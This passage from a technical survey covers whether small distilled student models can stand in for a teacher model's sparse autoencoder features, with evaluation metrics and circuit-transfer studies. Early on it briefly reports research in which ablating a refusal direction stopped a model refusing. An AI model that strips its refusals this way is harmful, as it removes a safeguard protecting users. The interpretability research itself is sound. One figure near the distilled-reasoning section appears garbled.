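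Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each prompt's activation before subtracting the feature strengths, so that the encoder receives only normal activations and the differences can be negative. They left testing this to future work, but the forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* provides limited supporting evidence. It used gradient pursuit to reduce a refusal vector for Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to two features. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the averages ranked the same two features highest. Removing the direction these features define stopped the model refusing at least as well as removing the original vector did, though on only 100 test prompts. The post found no small set of features that reproduced sycophancy steering in two generations of Gemma.

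Negative features can matter a lot for steering. Conmy and Nanda, in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, decomposed a vector that made GPT-2 XL talk about weddings. When they kept only the interpretable features from the positive prompt, the vector steered much worse. Adding a few features from the negative prompt improved it drastically, although Conmy and Nanda couldn't explain why. A vector for anger was much simpler, and a single anger feature worked better than the original vector.

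With a token-level student, the safest approach is to encode every token, average the feature strengths for each class, and subtract one class's averages from the other's, as Mayne and colleagues propose. With a pooled student, one can project the contrast vector onto the decoder directions. This uses no encoder constants and allows negative scores, but it can't distinguish an increase in feature 3517 from a decrease in feature 14004.

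A contrast vector computed from a student's outputs has one advantage over a single document's vector. If ē_A and ē_B are the student's average errors on the two classes, then:

student's contrast vector = teacher's contrast vector + (ē_A − ē_B)

Any error that is the same on average for both classes cancels, leaving only error that depends on the class. This remaining error could be large if the student's training text had much more of one class than the other.

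### Training the student on pooled features

Another way to avoid the averaging problem is to train the student to predict the teacher's SAE features directly from the text. To produce the training targets, the teacher processes each document, its SAE encodes every token, and each feature's strengths across the tokens are combined into one number. This applies the encoder only to the teacher's real token activations, and applies its thresholds before any averaging.

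Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show how useful such targets can be in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, though they don't use a student model. They run documents through Llama 3.3 70B and a 65,536-feature SAE at layer 50, and keep each feature's highest activation on any token. This gives each document a vector in which every number has a label. The documents can come from anywhere, including other AI models, because Llama is used only to read them.

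Jiang and colleagues used these vectors to compare collections of text. The features that differed most between two collections matched known differences fairly well, and this method cost between a half and an eighth as much as having a language model read the texts. In one comparison, they found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. The vectors were also good for finding documents by a property that the text doesn't mention. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding model returned texts about loops, while the SAE vectors returned texts that repeat themselves.

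The choice of SAE makes a large difference. In one test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten documents with unusual combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 others. The Llama SAE recovered the combinations. A 65,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B recovered some of them, with much more noise. A 16,000-feature one recovered none, probably because it often lacked the relevant features. For example, none of its feature labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic. In document search, the number of features mattered more than whether the model had 2 or 9 billion parameters. A small model with a large SAE may therefore be a better teacher than a larger model with a small SAE.

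#### Maximum or average

Taking the maximum preserves brief mentions. In the averaging example, the feature that fired on one token gets a value of 10 instead of 0.1. But the maximum tends to rise with a document's length, and it doesn't show whether a feature fired once or throughout. Der and colleagues found that adding up each feature's strengths described a whole response much better than taking the maximum.

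The maximum is also a risky way to combine readings from a token-level student. Suppose each silent feature has a 0.135% chance of firing falsely on each token, as in the 3s case above. If the errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false firing in a 500-token document is:

1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 49%

Taking the maximum over tokens would therefore wrongly mark about 8,000 of the 16,384 features as present. With an average, a single false firing of strength 5 adds only 0.01. Training the student to predict the pooled features keeps errors from accumulating across tokens, because the student makes one prediction per feature for the whole document.

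#### Costs of this approach

As with seq2feature, a student trained on features can't be used with probes or contrast vectors. Adding another SAE later means running the teacher again, unless someone saved its activations. The output layer can also become large. A student of width 512 needs about 8 million weights to predict 16,384 features and about 134 million to predict 262,144.

Some features may be hard to predict from a summary of the document. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from an ordinary text embedding, whether each feature fires anywhere in a document. Features for the chemical industry and religious ceremonies were among the easiest to predict, while those for web addresses and command-line arguments were among the hardest. The features that were hard to predict could be labeled about as accurately as the others, so they weren't just noise. A student might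 do better if it keeps a separate vector for each token, predicts features from each one, and combines the predictions only at the end.

The averaging problem doesn't arise when the teacher is an embedding model, since its output is already one vector per passage. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trains SAEs directly on such vectors to interpret search results. *LEAF* showed that small students can reproduce embedding vectors fairly accurately, so an SAE trained on the teacher's vectors may also work on the student's. The features would then describe the embedding model, not a chat model's middle layers.

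### Tools that still need the teacher

An accurate student can replace the teacher for any tool that only reads an activation. Tools that measure or change what the model does next also need the teacher's later layers.

| Tool | Token-level student | Pooled student |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes, for the average score |
| Contrast vector, for scoring text | Yes | Yes |
| SAE encoder | Yes | Only with an SAE trained on averages |
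| Decoder projection or gradient pursuit | Yes | Yes, with the problems described above |
| Splicing | Only with the teacher's later layers | No |
| Steering | Needs the running teacher | Needs the running teacher |
| Attribution graph | Needs the teacher | Needs the teacher |

A linear probe's score for a pooled vector can't show how many tokens scored above zero, for the same reason the encoder fails on averages.

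Splicing replaces an activation with a substitute, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the predictions worsen. When Conmy and Nanda replaced activations in GPT-2 XL with an SAE's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06. A token-level student can supply the substitute vectors for this test, but measuring their effect requires running the teacher's remaining layers.

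Steering changes the text a model writes, so adding a vector to the student's output achieves nothing by itself. But the student could process a million documents to estimate a contrast vector, which researchers could then add to the teacher's residual stream. Testing whether that vector steers the teacher requires running the teacher.

An attribution graph estimates how features at one layer affect features at later layers and the final output. Building one requires features from several layers and a backward pass, which traces the effects back through the model's weights. A student trained to match one layer doesn't reproduce the teacher's later layers, so it can't be used to trace effects through them. Even if it matched several layers, it might compute their activations differently, so a graph of the student's connections might not explain the teacher.

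## Measuring whether the student's features match the teacher's

Researchers test a student by running the same held-out documents through both models and comparing the results. The easiest comparison is between activations, but it is also the weakest test of whether the teacher's SAE will find the right features in the student. Every test needs a baseline, because a student whose activations don't depend on the text at all can score well on some of them.

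### Comparing activations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular way to compare two networks, but it is too lenient for a stand-in. For each model, one subtracts the average activation, takes the dot product between every pair of documents' activations, and puts the results in a table K. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

CKA = (K_S · K_T) / (|K_S| |K_T|)

CKA depends only on the dot products between activations, so rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change it. A rotated copy of the teacher therefore gets a perfect score of 1, even though the teacher's SAE would find the wrong features in it. A low CKA still rules out a good match.

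Cosine similarity compares the student's activation ĥ with the teacher's activation h directly, so it penalises a rotation. However, a few very large coordinates can determine almost the whole score. Suppose the teacher's activation is (100, 3, 0) and the student's is (100, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 10,000 / 10,009, or 0.999, though they agree only on the first coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few coordinates dominated cosine similarity in all four of the transformer language models they tested. In GPT-2's final layer, randomly chosen pairs of tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. In such a layer, student features with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the teacher's might be little closer than those of an unrelated token. The researchers also set single coordinates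 to zero to measure the effect on the model's predictions, and found that the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity didn't dominate the predictions.

One way to compare features is to standardise each coordinate first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When comparing a student with its teacher, it is best to use the teacher's means and standard deviations for both models, because standardising each model separately would hide a constant offset or a wrong scale in the student's features.

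Explained variance is stricter. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the standard formula to score SAEs, and the same formula works for students:

explained variance = 1 − Σ|h − ĥ|² / Σ|h − μ|²

Here μ is the teacher's average activation. A student that always outputs μ scores zero, and an activation of the wrong magnitude counts as an error. But the directions with the most variance still get the most weight.

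Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this matters in ten language models. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, because of the very large activations discussed earlier. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then:

unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

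When an SAE reproduces the main direction almost perfectly, nearly all the unexplained variance lies outside that direction. The unexplained share of the variance there is then approximately the overall unexplained share divided by 1 − w, where w is the main direction's share of the total variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

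For Gemma Scope 2, the suite that includes the Gemma student's SAE, the unexplained share of variance was about 2.1 times as high outside the main direction as it was overall. If a student of such a layer got the main direction right and explained 90% of the variance overall, it would explain only about 79% of the variance outside that direction.

Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models. It reduced the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%. Calculating explained variance both with and without the main direction is therefore safer.

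### Comparing features one at a time

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) give an example of a student that is highly similar to its teacher but whose features match the teacher's poorly. They applied GPT-2's SAEs to both GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student trained on GPT-2's predictions, and correlated each feature's strength across the two models.

| GPT-2 layer | DistilGPT-2 layer | Cosine similarity | Correlation per feature |
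|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.887 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.655 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.184 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.927 | 0.53 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.927 | 0.53 |

The pair of layers with the highest cosine similarity, 0.989, has a lower feature correlation than the two pairs at 0.927, so cosine similarity doesn't correctly rank how well the pairs' features match. These figures are a reason to distrust cosine similarity, but DistilGPT-2 wasn't trained to match activations, so they can't be used to predict how well the features of a stand-in that was would match.

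For feature i, the per-feature correlation is:

rᵢ = correlation, across texts, between feature i's strength in the student and in the teacher

A high rᵢ means that the student ranks texts by that feature much as the teacher does, but correlation ignores scale. In the middle and late pairs with a correlation of 0.53, features were only about half as strong in DistilGPT-2 as in GPT-2, which would matter to anyone using a fixed cut-off.

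With a token-level student, one can also check whether each feature fires on the right tokens:

precision = firings the two models share / all the student's firings

recall = firings the two models share / all the teacher's firings

In the earlier made-up example with 50 true firings and 22 false ones, recall is nearly 100% but precision is 69%. Plain accuracy is useless here because so few features should fire. If 50 of 16,384 should, a student on which none fire still has an accuracy of about 99.7%.

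It is best to calculate precision and recall separately for each feature and report the spread, because pooling all firings gives most of the weight to common features, such as those for punctuation. Both measures ignore how strongly a feature fires, so they work best alongside the correlation.

### Overlap of the top features

Top-k overlap compares the lists that people actually read:

overlap = number of features in both top-k lists / k

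Top-k overlap doesn't account for the order within the lists. Reporting it at several values of k, such as 5, 20 and 100, shows whether the lists disagree only near the cut-off.

Two random lists of 20 features from 16,384 share 0.024 features on average (20 × 20 / 16,384). The Gemma student's overlap of 0.32 on unfamiliar text is about 6 features out of 20, over 250 times as many. But random lists are an easy baseline to beat, because features whose directions lie partly along the activations' main direction probably score highly on almost every document. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such features in each of their SAEs, enough to fill a top-20 list.

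A fairer baseline is the overlap between the student's list for one document and the teacher's list for a different one. If the two lists share six features just because those six top every list, then an overlap of 0.32 shows almost no knowledge of the document. One way to adjust for this is:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The adjusted overlap is 0 when the student's overlap with the teacher is no higher than it would be for mismatched documents, and 1 when the match is perfect. The table shows the adjusted values of the Gemma student's two figures for some possible baselines.

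| Overlap for mismatched documents | Adjusted, familiar text (0.60) | Adjusted, unfamiliar text (0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (random lists) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

A simple model trained for the same task is another useful baseline. According to *Competitive AI safety is the loss function*, a linear model that uses only word counts scored 84% on the top-five test, compared with about 95% for the seq2feature probe. Most of the probe's success on this test therefore doesn't require information about word order.

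The same post shows that a top-k score can miss a drop in accuracy. On legal and medical text, which the probe never saw in training, its top-five score was still 94%, but its accuracy at telling whether a given feature fires in a passage fell from 90% to 75%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe can do well on the top-five test by naming features that fire nearly everywhere, but that doesn't help when it has to judge each feature separately.

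### How a shared profile inflates correlation

The Gemma student's correlations of 0.79 and 0.58 have a similar problem. They compare the two models' scores across all features within a document, whereas rᵢ compares one feature across many documents. Within a document, some features score higher than others whatever the text is about. One can write feature i's score on document d as:

score = pᵢ + u_dᵢ

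where pᵢ is the feature's average score over all documents and u_dᵢ is the part specific to this document. The values of pᵢ form a profile that all documents share. If that profile accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores, and the specific parts of two documents are unrelated, the correlation between the two documents is:

Var(p) / (Var(p) + Var(u)) = 0.75

Two documents with nothing in common would therefore correlate at 0.75. If a student ignored its input and always output the average vector, its scores would be exactly pᵢ. With no unrelated part to lower the correlation, it would be √0.75, or 0.87, which is higher than the Gemma student's 0.79.

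The next table shows what a correlation of 0.79 would mean for different sizes of the shared profile, assuming that the student reproduces the profile exactly and that the student's document-specific scores vary as much as the teacher's.

| Variance from the shared profile | Correlation of the document-specific parts | Score of a student that always outputs the average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
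| 50% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.79 could be good or very poor, depending on the profile, and there are two simple ways to find out which. The first, centring, is to subtract each feature's average score over a reference collection before calculating the correlation, which leaves only the document-specific parts. The second, a shuffled-document control, is to correlate the student's scores for one document with the teacher's scores for another, which shows how much of the 0.79 comes from the profile.

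Fast's scores are plain projections, dᵢ · h̄, with no average subtracted, and he doesn't appear to have run a shuffled-document control. Without at least one of these, it's unclear how much of the 0.79 and 0.58 reflects the documents themselves. The drop from 0.79 to 0.58 is also hard to interpret, because the student may have been less accurate on the Pangram documents, or those documents may have less of a profile in common.

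The choice of documents to shuffle also matters. Pairing a recipe with a news story tests only whether the student distinguishes recipes from news. It is harder to distinguish two recipes of similar length, so pairing them is a better test for studying what sets a particular recipe apart.

### Why equal accuracy doesn't mean equal features

A downstream task, such as detecting AI-written text, tests whether the student is useful for that task. *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text* shows how little it can reveal about features. Classifiers trained on three different descriptions of the same texts had almost the same AUC:

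- 0.985 with 24,576 SAE features from GPT-2
- 0.978 with GPT-2's 768 raw activation coordinates
- 0.973 with counts of about 105,000 short word sequences

The word counts did nearly as well as the SAE's features without using a neural network. The same caution applies to the Gemma student's AUC.

Comparing the student's answers with the teacher's is more informative than comparing them with the correct labels. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 90% accurate disagree on 20% of documents if they never make a mistake on the same one. For a contrast vector, one can correlate the two models' scores across documents, preferably within each class. Otherwise the difference between the classes could produce a high correlation even if the models disagreed about every document within a class.

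Even then, agreement on one task tests only the directions that the task uses.

### Splicing the student's activations into the teacher

With a token-level student, splicing tests whether the activations contain what the teacher's later layers need. *Aligned Training* gives the usual score for an SAE's reconstructions:

recovered loss = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the teacher's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the substitute activations, and H₀ is the loss with all activations at that layer set to zero. A perfect substitute scores 1.

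This score makes reconstructions look better than they are because it compares them with zeroing a layer, which ruins the model. Neuronpedia gives the Gemma 2 2B SAE a score of 0.99, although splicing in its reconstructions raises the model's perplexity by about 12%. If zeroing a layer of Gemma 2 9B raised its loss to about 12, even the affine map that increased that model's loss by 39% would score 0.90. The raw increase in loss is therefore more useful than the score.

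The loss can also stay the same while the predictions change, if some get better and others get worse. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after the substitution.

#### When reconstruction and splicing disagree

To a first approximation, an error e in the activation changes the loss by g · e, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Explained variance doesn't depend on g, so an error along a direction in which the activation varies little, but which strongly affects the predictions, can raise the loss a lot while barely lowering the explained variance.

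An informal research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, compared SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The larger model's SAEs explained more variance, but splicing in their reconstructions raised its loss by a larger percentage. With eight active features per token at a middle layer, explained variance was 81% for the small model and 96% for the large one, while loss rose by 66% and about 76%, respectively. The pattern was the same at all six levels of sparsity.

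The larger model's squared error was nearly four times as large, but its activations had 18 times as much variance, so its error was smaller relative to the variance. Comparing explained variance between students of different teachers or different layers is therefore risky. Cosine similarity, despite its weakness with large coordinates, correctly showed that the larger model's reconstructions were worse.

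The splicing result is less certain. The researcher trained each SAE only once, and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped with eight active features. When the researcher trained the SAEs with 32 active features on ten times as much text, the larger model did better on splicing too.

Delisle and Tan cite a related finding by Saraswatula and Klindt, who rescaled activations so that all directions had equal variance before training SAEs. Reconstruction got worse, but small sets of features became better at detecting concepts.

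#### Separating the student's errors from the SAE's

Splicing the student's activations in directly tests only the student. To test the features as well, one can pass each model's activations through the SAE and splice in the two reconstructions separately. The SAE causes some loss even with the teacher's own activations, so only the extra loss with the student's activations is due to the student.

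Splicing has the same blind spot for rare features as squared error, since they barely affect the average prediction loss.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* also removes the most active features and measures how much the model's predictions change. One could adapt this test for a student by removing the features on the student's list from the teacher's activations, then repeating the test with the teacher's list. If the student's list contains the features that matter, the two effects should be similar. The test would work even for a pooled student, because it requires only the student's list of features.

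### A minimal test protocol

Testing a student takes much less computation than training it. Running the teacher on 1,000 test documents takes 1% of the computation needed to collect activations for 100,000 training documents. A feature that occurs in 5% of documents would appear in about 50 of the test documents, enough to estimate its recall to within about 11 percentage points if the true recall is 80%.

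1. Set aside 1,000 documents from the training source and 1,000 from the source the student will be used on. Remove near-duplicates of training documents, and keep a separate reference collection for calculating averages.
2. Decide in advance which features or contrast vectors matter and how much disagreement is acceptable. Someone sorting documents by one contrast vector can tolerate errors that would ruin a list of features.
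3. Run both models on every document, and calculate explained variance with and without the main direction.
4. Centre the feature scores using the teacher's averages from the reference collection. Report the correlation for each feature across documents, including the worst results among the features chosen in step 2. For a token-level student, add precision and recall.
5. Calculate the top-20 overlap for matching documents, then for mismatched documents of the same type and similar length.
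6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with two simple substitutes for the student: one that always outputs the teacher's average activation, and a linear model that predicts the activation from word counts. Correlation across documents is undefined for the constant substitute, so use correlation within documents there.
7. Run the teacher with 8-bit weights through the same tests. Its scores show roughly how much agreement to expect from a very close copy.
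8. For a token-level student, splice its activations into the teacher, with and without the SAE, and report the raw increase in loss and the KL divergence.

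## How much of a teacher's internal workings a distilled student keeps

A student can do well on all of these tests and still compute its activations in different steps from the teacher. That matters to anyone who wants to find circuits in the small model and assume that the large one has them too, though not to someone sorting documents by topic. Nobody seems to have looked for circuits in a student trained on activations, so the evidence comes from ordinary distilled models, which learned to match a teacher's predictions.

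### GPT-2 and its six-layer student

DistilGPT-2 should be an easy case because it started with copies of every other layer of its teacher, GPT-2, and both models use vectors of 768 numbers. DistilGPT-2 has 6 layers and GPT-2 has 12. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran 1,000 short stories through both models and compared their layers. They paired the layers by number (layer 5 with layer 5) and also by relative depth (the student's last layer with the teacher's last).

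| Part of the model | CKA, same number | CKA, same depth |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Late | 0.314 | 0.790 |

Pairing student and teacher layers by relative depth gives a closer match than pairing them by layer number, especially in the late layers. DistilGPT-2's last layer resembles GPT-2's last layer far more than it resembles GPT-2's layer 5, so the student seems to fit the teacher's whole sequence of steps into half as many layers instead of stopping halfway.

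Even with the better pairing, the average CKA of 0.921 makes the student look much closer to the teacher than the feature correlations given earlier, which reached only 0.53. One reason is that CKA ignores rotation. Another is that Faumi and Sumanathilaka calculated CKA on each story's average activation but compared features token by token, which is a harder test.

### Too many active features

The feature correlations themselves may be wrong. They come from a public set of SAEs for GPT-2, which Bloom (2024) describes in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. On GPT-2's own activations, an average token has between 12 and 71 active features, depending on the layer. Yet Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that DistilGPT-2 has thousands fewer active features than GPT-2 at same-numbered layers, with a maximum difference of 7,178.

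A student can't lose more active features than its teacher had. Even the smallest drop they report, 68, is more than the 59 or so features that GPT-2 normally has active at the busiest of the layers they compared. Perhaps the figures count something else, such as how many different features fire at least once across many tokens. If they are counts per token, the SAEs were probably receiving the wrong input, and there are several ways this could have happened:

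- **Location.** According to Neuronpedia, these SAEs read the residual stream before the numbered layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma SAEs read it after the layer, so it is easy to be one layer off.
- **Length.** Bloom trained the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and the stories had 64 to 256. In the discussion under Bloom's post, researchers found that the SAEs work much less well beyond 128 tokens.
- **The constant.** These SAEs subtract the decoder's constant from an activation before encoding it. Code that skips this step shifts the input of every feature.

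Such problems are common. In the same discussion, Bloom loaded another researcher's SAEs and at first got far too many active features.

False firings could push the correlations in either direction, so the measurement that gave 0.53 needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. CKA doesn't use the SAEs, so this problem doesn't affect it. Anyone testing a student can avoid the uncertainty by first running the SAE on the teacher alone and comparing the number of active features with the published number.

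### Choosing a name and comparing years

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested two circuits that earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2. One completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the park. John gave a ball to", where the answer is "Mary". It uses 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and "name movers" in layers 9 to 11 copy the remaining name to the output.

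GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 94.8% of 1,000 prompts, and DistilGPT-2 did so in 35.2%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student is systematically wrong. On a typical prompt, GPT-2 makes the right name about 19 times as likely as the wrong one, while DistilGPT-2 makes the wrong name about 1.6 times as likely. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the student favours whichever name it has seen more often. Some student heads had attention patterns that correlated with a name mover's at up to 0.78, but none of these heads favoured the right name.

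The other circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. GPT-2 gives valid endings a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2 gives them 0.750, or 87.7% as much. This ratio slightly overstates what the student kept, because a model that misreads the starting year still gets some endings right. Corrupting the prompts lowers the probability by 0.547. If that figure is for GPT-2, the baseline is about 0.31, and DistilGPT-2 keeps about 81% of GPT-2's advantage over it.

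Head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2 does much of the comparing. Head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 has almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives distillation if its steps fit within the student's depth and collapses otherwise. This is plausible, but their evidence is one success and one failure in a single pair of models, which many other explanations would fit. They checked only parts of the year circuit in the student, and they acknowledge that the student may handle names by a mechanism they didn't look for.

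### Remapped or inherited?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the head's move from layer 9 to layer 4 as active remapping. A simpler explanation is that the student's head started as a copy of the teacher's. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied the same two models on a different task, continuing a series of numbers scattered through a text. They matched three pairs of heads by function, and measured how much a model's preference for the right number fell when they disabled each head:

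| What the head does | Teacher's head | Student's head | Fall in teacher | Fall in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Helps find the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

In each of the three pairs, both heads have the same number. With 12 heads in a layer, that would happen by chance about once in 1,728 times. The layers of all three pairs also agree with one list in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's paper, which matches the student's layers 0 to 5 with the teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11.

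If those are the layers that DistilGPT-2 copied, the year-comparing head probably survived because training didn't change it much. The failure on names is then harder to explain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka count 19 of the 26 heads as missing because those 19 are in layers 6 to 11. But the student would have started with copies of every head in layers 7, 9 and 11, including three of the five name movers.

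The causal test covered the seven student heads whose layer and head numbers match those of a circuit head in the teacher, but five would have come from a different teacher layer. The collapse on the task is real, but its cause could be the loss of layers 8 and 10, changes to the copied heads during training, or both.

Head 5 in layer 1 is an exception to this account. It matters nearly as much to the year task in DistilGPT-2 as in GPT-2, though DistilGPT-2's version would have started as a copy of a head in GPT-2's layer 2. On their own task, Haskins and Adams found no student counterpart to GPT-2's head 5 in layer 1.

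### Fewer components doing more of the work

The last two columns of the table show how studying the student could mislead someone about the teacher. Disabling the student's number-detecting head removes most of the student's preference for the right answer, which suggests that the ability depends on that one head. Doing the same in GPT-2, the teacher, removes only a third of the preference, probably because other heads can do some of the same work.

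Haskins and Adams also found that one of the student's feed-forward blocks, the components that process each token separately, seems to combine the work of two of the teacher's. Another of the teacher's blocks slightly favours repeating the last number, which is wrong. The student has no counterpart, so studying DistilGPT-2 wouldn't reveal this cause of GPT-2's mistakes.

In experiments, DistilBERT relied on fewer components than BERT, and a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 8B relied on fewer than its teacher. On average, disabling a component did 2.6 to 4 times as much damage in the student as in the teacher. A student with half as many layers has half as many components to share the work, so we would expect the damage to roughly double for that reason alone.

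Haskins and Adams propose a score for how closely a student's workings match its teacher's. For each teacher component, they find the most similar student component and calculate:

alignment = average of similarity × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

I_T and I_S measure the two components' influence on the task, from 0 to 1. DistilGPT-2 scores 0.92 on the name task, although the reported figures imply that it prefers the wrong name there too. It scores 0.94 on a version of the series task with number words, where it also prefers the wrong answer.

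The score is so high because most components hardly affect the task in either model, and these count as good matches. GPT-2 has 156 heads and feed-forward blocks in total. Suppose 10 of them have an influence of 1 in the teacher and 0 in the student, and the other 146 have no influence in either. If every similarity is 0.95, the score is 146 × 0.95 / 156, or 0.89, even though the student has lost every component that mattered. Averaging only over components that matter in at least one model would help.

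### What students learn from outputs alone

Haskins and Adams cite an earlier study by Wu and colleagues (2024), *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, which found that standard distillation often leads students to take shortcuts, relying on simple cues that merely tend to accompany the right answer. Training the student to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, or to match the teacher's internal representations, reduced the problem but did not guarantee that the teacher's mechanism carried over.

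*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures which combinations of words in a prompt affect a model's answer. For example, "green hand" means a beginner, which neither word means alone. The paper tests six methods of output distillation on students from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, and compares the strongest tenth of each model's combinations.

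The students shared 20% to 22% of the teacher's strongest combinations before distillation and 21% to 32% afterwards. Two unrelated lists would share about 10%. Distillation therefore usually makes a student depend on the same words as its teacher a little more, but most of the strongest combinations still differ.

### Features that only the student has

The teacher's SAE can't detect features that exist only in the student, so a study like Faumi and Sumanathilaka's would miss them. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* looks for such features with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reads two models at once. Each feature has a single strength but a separate decoder direction for each model. The sizes of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature:

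share = size in distilled model / (size in original model + size in distilled model)

The paper compares Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using activations from halfway through each model. A share of 0.5 means both models use a feature equally, and a share near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the distilled model.

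The distilled and original models shared most features. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for self-correction, often involving the word "wait", and some for checking an answer. Removing distilled-side features that often fire on words such as "wait" and "therefore" made those words much less likely in the distilled model but had little effect on the original. Strengthening a single feature made a distilled model generate very long reasoning about 5 − 1.

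This comparison is between each student and the model it started from, so it can't show whether the new features resemble anything in the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. It suggests that a distilled model gets most of its features from its starting weights, and that an SAE built for a different model could miss the features that make the distilled model interesting.

Features that the student has and the teacher lacks are harmless in a stand-in, as long as its output matches the teacher's activation. They become a problem only if someone uses the student's inner layers to draw conclusions about the teacher's.

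### Training a student to copy a circuit

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tried to deliberately transfer a mechanism from a teacher, Llama 3 8B, to students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The tasks were to remember which box contains which object, and to say where a character believes an object is after someone has moved it without the character seeing.

They first identified the teacher's circuit for each task. Next they disabled heads in both models one at a time, and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal had the most similar effect on accuracy. They then trained only the student's circuit heads, about 11% to 15% of the total, with this loss:

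loss = task loss + λ × sum over pairs of (1 − CKA)

The task loss rewards the student for giving the teacher's answers, and the second part rewards paired heads for treating the same prompts as similar to each other. λ sets the balance between the two. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter student. "Circuit only" means every head outside the circuit outputs a fixed average.

| Training | Boxes | Boxes, circuit only | Beliefs | Beliefs, circuit only |
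|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 70% | 58% | 56% |
| All weights, teacher's answers | 78% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers | 77% | 75% | 62% | 57% |
| Same, plus matching whole layers | 79% | 78% | 63% | 60% |
| Same, plus matching paired heads | 82% | 79% | 65% | 65% |
| Same, plus matching random heads | 63% | 61% | 49% | 41% |
| Teacher | 85% | 81% | 76% | 76% |

Matching the paired heads gave the best results on both tasks, though the student remained far behind the teacher on the belief task. Matching random pairs did worse than no training at all, so the benefit doesn't come from adding a CKA term alone.

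Better accuracy could still come from a different mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller student's heads on new prompts from the box task:

| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | With paired heads matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of paired heads' causal effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

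The rise in CKA is weak evidence that the student acquired something like its teacher's mechanism, because training directly optimized CKA. The other two measures weren't training targets, and they give the best available evidence that a student can acquire such a mechanism. Still, a rank correlation of 0.55 means the student is far from a copy of its teacher. All 20 of the student's most influential heads at the final token belonged to the circuit before training, but only 18 did afterwards, so some of the influence moved outside the circuit.

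The method needs a known circuit and a student that can already do the task to some extent. The pairing is also crude, since two heads can affect accuracy equally while computing different things.

Circuit distillation doesn't ensure that the teacher's sparse autoencoder (SAE) will work on the student. It matches paired heads using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotation, so the heads can compute the same thing in different coordinates. Activation distillation fixes the coordinates of the output, but the student can still compute that output by a different mechanism.

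### Matching activations and matching computation

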